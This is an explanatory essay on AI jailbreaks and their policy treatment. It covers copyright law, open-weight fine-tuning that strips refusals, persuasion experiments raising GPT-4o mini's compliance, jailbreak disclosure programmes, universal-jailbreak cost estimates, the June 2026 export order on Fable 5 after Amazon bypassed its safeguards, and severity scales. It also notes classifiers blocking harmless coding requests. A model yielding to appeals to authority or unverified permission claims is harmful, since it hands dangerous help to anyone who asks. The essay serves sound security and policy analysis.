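The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and showed ChatGPT reproducing passages from its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, meaning that they had used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

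The Register considered this accusation too, because researchers had cited it as a reason to fear legal action. She called it vague and not clearly linked to Section 1201. Applying that section would be strange anyway, because it protects works from people who lack the copyright owner's authority, and the Times owned the articles.

### Open-weight models as owned copies

The closest counterpart in AI to a jailbroken phone is probably an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and altered. The user has no account to lose, and no provider pays for the electricity. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, until it no longer refuses requests. The change lasts, and the developer can't undo it with an update.

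According to a paper that the academic supporters cited in 2024, independent testing concentrated on Meta's open models because researchers could attack them locally without risking their accounts. The supporters had no example of Section 1201 obstructing such work. The Register also doubted that fine-tuning could violate Section 1201, partly because of a study in which safety training wore off when people fine-tuned a model for innocent purposes, which makes it hard to describe that training as an effective access control.

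Many developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta does with its Llama models, so a user may own the computer but have only conditional rights to the copy of the model on it. The Copyright Office faced the same problem with the iPhone in 2010.

Altering an open-weight model gives the user control over it, as jailbreaking does with an iPhone, but the user gains that control differently. Apple tried to stop people from changing its software, so they had to find a flaw before they could. A developer who publishes a model's parameters has already given users what they need to change it. The licence may prohibit some changes, but there is no technical barrier to break. Owning the computer a model runs on also doesn't make a dangerous answer any safer for other people.

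### Liberation and persuasion

Some jailbreakers prefer to see themselves as setting the model free, in which case it hardly matters who owns it. The original DAN text described its character as having "broken free of the typical confines of AI". One of the best-known jailbreakers, who publishes prompts for new models soon after their release, uses the name Pliny the Liberator.

It is misleading to say that a jailbreak liberates the model, since the next conversation starts with the same refusals. The jailbreakers themselves gain the freedom to read an answer that the provider wanted to withhold. That freedom may be worth arguing for, as some of DAN's makers did, but the argument is about what a company should let its customers do and doesn't depend on the model being captive.

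People who attack models also describe the work in terms unrelated to prisons. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, first posted in 2023. They concluded that the attackers were usually searching for a model's limits by hand, without malice, and largely out of curiosity and for fun. The researchers compared the attackers' outlook to that of alchemists, and their title borrows from magic. Both images suit people who have learned which words work without knowing why. Neither implies that the attacker has a right to the result or is doing wrong.

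The method is more like persuasion than breaking out or casting spells. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested whether techniques that influence people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it to insult the user and to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic, both of which it tended to refuse. Across 28,000 conversations, they compared prompts that used one of seven persuasion techniques with similar prompts that used none. On average, the techniques raised compliance from 33 to 72 per cent.

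One technique was an appeal to authority. When told that someone with no knowledge of AI had vouched for the request, the model answered the lidocaine question about 5 per cent of the time. The rate was 95 per cent when the prompt named Andrew Ng, a famous AI researcher, instead. The effects were much smaller in a pilot test on the full-sized GPT-4o, so these numbers may not apply to larger or newer models. The model may have been following a pattern in the human writing it learned from, where people often comply after someone invokes an expert. The results don't show that it respected Ng, any more than DAN's points scheme showed that ChatGPT was afraid.

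Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found in August 2026 that real attackers often just claimed to have permission. Someone jailbreaking their own phone didn't have to prove that they owned it. A hosted model has to respond to strangers and usually can't check what they say about themselves, so an honest tester and a criminal can send it exactly the same claim.

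## How the word shapes research and policy, 2024 to 2026

An AI company that can't tell honest testers from criminals may ban both. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, asked companies to make two commitments to protect honest testers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and reported their findings responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Companies worried about impostors could let universities or other outside bodies decide who qualified. That October, the Copyright Office found that Section 1201 probably doesn't cover jailbreak prompts, which eased one legal worry but didn't protect testers from having their accounts suspended.

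The proposal borrowed from software security, as the word "jailbreak" encourages people to do. If a chatbot's explanation of how to make a weapon counts as a security flaw, an established routine applies. The finder reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it and may pay a reward, and the finder then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center, based at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. If people had called the same answer a product defect, they might have thought first of recalls and lawsuits.

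AI companies have adopted only part of this routine, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in August 2026 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their schemes for reporting flaws, which cover problems such as stolen data and faulty logins. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

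Google explains that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers that users report bad answers through its products. This argument has some merit, since DAN's makers could reword a prompt quickly. But the two critics tried Google's reporting tools and found that they could report individual answers but not describe a technique. They also argued that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

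OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and then sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and a researcher whose technique works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. Anyone who won't sign can keep quiet or post the technique publicly, where criminals can also find it.

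Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 is much closer to the older custom. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the US government forced Fable 5 offline.

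They also object that companies grade the findings themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an interest in grading them as minor. They would prefer an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, to grade reports and pass them to every affected developer. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so he knows the current system well and would also have a stake in whatever replaced it.

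### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Developers no longer expect to stop every jailbreak. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. If some jailbreaks will always work, developers need to know how much each one lets an attacker do.

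Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes between minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. An attacker breaking into a company's network needs help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works for only one of them is of limited use.

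Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, though not steadily. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that in January 2026 Anthropic tested a new defence with 1,700 hours of attacks and found no universal jailbreak. The next month the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

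FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four models by estimating what an attacker using FAR.AI's software would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. Researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and wrote the software to recombine them automatically. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to the four models under identical conditions. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks.

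Finding a jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. Skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models, and FAR.AI held some attacks back from the test. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The test is therefore better evidence that Grok and Gemini were weak than that the other two were secure. "Universal" also has no agreed meaning. FAR.AI uses it for jailbreaks that work across a single domain, while CNAS's main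 example is DAN, which worked on almost any kind of forbidden request.

### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, which had classifiers meant to block dangerous security work, went to the public. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security a week earlier, and officials had made clear that this release would be its first test, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

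Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws that an attacker could use and, in one case, to write code showing how. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to say that the models could be jailbroken, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported.

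Officials consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and decided they had "proof". They urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model. He asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. US export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and can treat giving it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer either model. The order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone.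 CNAS calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

That night Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which the government had supplied only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model for a jailbreak like this, no company could release a new model.

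The administration described something much more serious. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, wrote the next day that the jailbreak had defeated the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". A senior official speaking to Fox Business accused the company of "recklessness". Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

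People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused a fix. They told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first maintained that this was "not a real issue". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's report of another official saying that the government spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

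Semafor reported that suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos, as well as the jailbreak, influenced the June order. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned China when they discussed the jailbreak.

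Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the finding was. It reported that eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them, and officials were much less specific when they spoke to reporters. The remedy of blocking one behaviour also fits Anthropic's account, since it would have done little about a jailbreak that opened up everything Mythos could do. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to cooperate, because the two sides' accounts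 of the calls conflict and rest largely on unnamed sources.

### What "jailbreak" left undecided

Sacks and Anthropic could both call the Amazon technique a jailbreak because Anthropic defines one as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. The definition doesn't specify how much the technique unlocks. This mattered less on a phone, because someone with a jailbroken iPhone could generally install any program that would run on it. An official who hears that Fable has been jailbroken might reasonably assume that it now does whatever Mythos does.

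Anthropic's safety margin added to the confusion. A larger margin makes a classifier block more harmless requests, which people can then get answered only through a jailbreak. Anthropic had made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model, so critics had more opportunities to report that they had jailbroken it.

The word also made the remedy sound simpler than it was. Sacks wanted the jailbreak patched, as Apple used to patch its phones. Apple could fix the iPhone's TIFF flaw without stopping owners from viewing images. Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

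CNAS blamed the lack of an established process more than either side. It recommended that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. Officials would then consider how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain it. The response could range from a patch to cutting off public access. In June the government went almost directly to cutting off access, while the severity of the finding was still disputed.

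### A scale for severity

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
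| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 and assessors don't score the other axes.

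Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging component used by a vast number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, so the assessors would have gone on to the other axes. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score nothing for breadth, but the assessors could still raise the level, because the draft lists a new and critical flaw in widely used software among the reasons to do so.

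Now suppose somebody uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is level 0. It would stay at level 0 even if the technique took one prompt and everybody knew it.

The Amazon finding would also have scored at or near level 0 if Anthropic's tests were right, but high on both capability gain and breadth if the officials were right about access to Mythos's full abilities. Using the scale would have focused the argument on whether other models could do the same thing, which both sides could test, though it would not have settled the argument by itself.

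Because the score also depends on a comparison with other models, a jailbreak of one company's model can lose points when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. That makes sense for judging a single finding, since an attacker could use the competitor's model. The problem is that every developer's jailbreaks could score lower as the models available to attackers become more dangerous.

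Another scoring system, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, avoids this problem but has a different one. It gives a mark out of ten for how many companies and models a technique works on, how many subjects it can be adapted to, and how good the answers are. The formula doesn't account for what other tools can do, so a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell could score the same today as in 2021.

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber thought this a reasonable start but warned that CVSS had often misled the people who relied on it. A CVSS base score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using the scores to decide how quickly federal bodies must fix flaws. Anthropic's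 draft improves on CVSS in one respect, because it accounts for what attackers can already do. But it scores the technique without accounting for where it is used, even though the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

The newsletter also questioned whether AI companies should own a scale used to grade their products. It favoured building on the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, the security organisation whose lists already class jailbreaking as prompt injection. The newsletter's writer acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. A representative of Anthropic is also a founding member.

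In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum represents more of the industry than Anthropic and its partners did, but developers would still be grading themselves.

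The June order has also affected what jailbreakers publish. Pliny the Liberator, normally quick to publish, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 too. In July 2026 Pliny announced a universal technique but withheld it, for fear of "more model bans". Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it, so that criminals can't use it first. But a fix would not necessarily remove Pliny's worry about government bans, and unless Pliny told the developers privately, they would not know what to fix.
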